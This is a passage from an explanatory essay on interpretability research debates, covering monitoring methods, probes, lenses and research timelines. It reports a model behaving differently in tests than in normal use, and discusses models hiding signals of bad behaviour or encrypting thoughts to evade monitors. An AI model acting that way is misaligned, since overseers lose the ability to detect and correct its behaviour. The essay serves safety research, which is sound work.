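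The work on compact proofs supports him, because the shortest proofs gave weak guarantees even for tiny networks, and the problem gets worse in deeper networks. Researchers would also have to define deception precisely enough to prove something about it.

Testing can show that a problem is rare. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in a million, three million random test conversations would include at least one example about 95% of the time. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Evidence from inside the model is especially valuable when its behavior differs between the two.

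Combining imperfect methods can improve the odds of catching a problem, depending on how much the cases they miss overlap. Suppose that reading transcripts catches 80% of serious incidents and a probe also catches 80%. If their failures are independent, together they catch 96%. If the probe catches exactly the same incidents, the total is still 80%. A method that looks weak on its own can therefore be worth having if it catches incidents the others miss.

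Amodei wants a scan that finds most problems and Gao wants a better debugger, but neither asks for a proof. Blocking every jailbreak would come closer to requiring a proof, because an attacker needs only one missed jailbreak. For most other purposes, both want to improve the odds of safety, and they disagree about which research will improve them most.

### When models stop writing down their reasoning

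Much of today's monitoring relies on models writing out their reasoning in text that people or other models can read. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings weaken the case for relying on text alone, but they do not show that probes and lenses will fail, since those methods measure the model's internal activity directly.

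The simple internal methods are less certain to keep working. A probe learns from labelled examples and may fail in situations unlike them, and DeepMind's disappointing results on unfamiliar data suggest that making probes sparser does not solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also gives reason to check any probe against networks with random weights. The Jacobian lens doesn't need labelled examples of deception, but it can show only concepts that later layers tend to turn into words.

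If developers use a signal of bad behaviour to train a model, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of behaving better. A commenter on Gao's essay argues that this limits how useful practical interpretability can be. Using the signal only to choose between training methods would slow the problem down. The commenter suggests that a deeper understanding might be more robust because it would let developers correct the cause. Another commenter imagines a model that encrypts its thoughts so that a monitor could not read them.

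This is probably the best argument for continuing the ambitious work, but it is still mostly untested. A full account of the weights would have to include any code that a model used to hide its reasoning. A partial attribution graph might show the same activity only as an error node. Researchers could test the claim by training small models to evade a probe and comparing how well simple and more detailed methods detect what the models hide. The hidden-goal experiment, in which some teams used interpretability to find a planted flaw, is a step towards such a test.

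### How much time remains

Amodei estimated that a reliable scan would take five to ten years to develop, but warned that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The DeepMind team is uncertain about the timing, but thinks powerful AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years of December 2025 that it prefers work that would produce results in that time. It would favour proxy tasks even if powerful AI were 20 years away, because it thinks researchers make faster progress with frequent feedback. A supporter of ambitious work replies to Gao that a research direction is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI systems.

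The record so far favours the shorter-term work for models already in use. Claude 3.5 Haiku was about five months old when Anthropic published attribution graphs for it, and much stronger models have since replaced it. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a result before the model's release. An explanation that takes years is useful only if it applies to later models, as Gao hopes it will. Induction heads recur across many models, but the evidence from Haiku that whole lines of verse depend on a planned rhyme has not been clearly reproduced in open models.

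Work that would take people ten years might take much less time if AI agents could do most of it reliably. So far, though, agents have struggled to find the features that cause a model's behaviour, which is what a safety investigation needs most.
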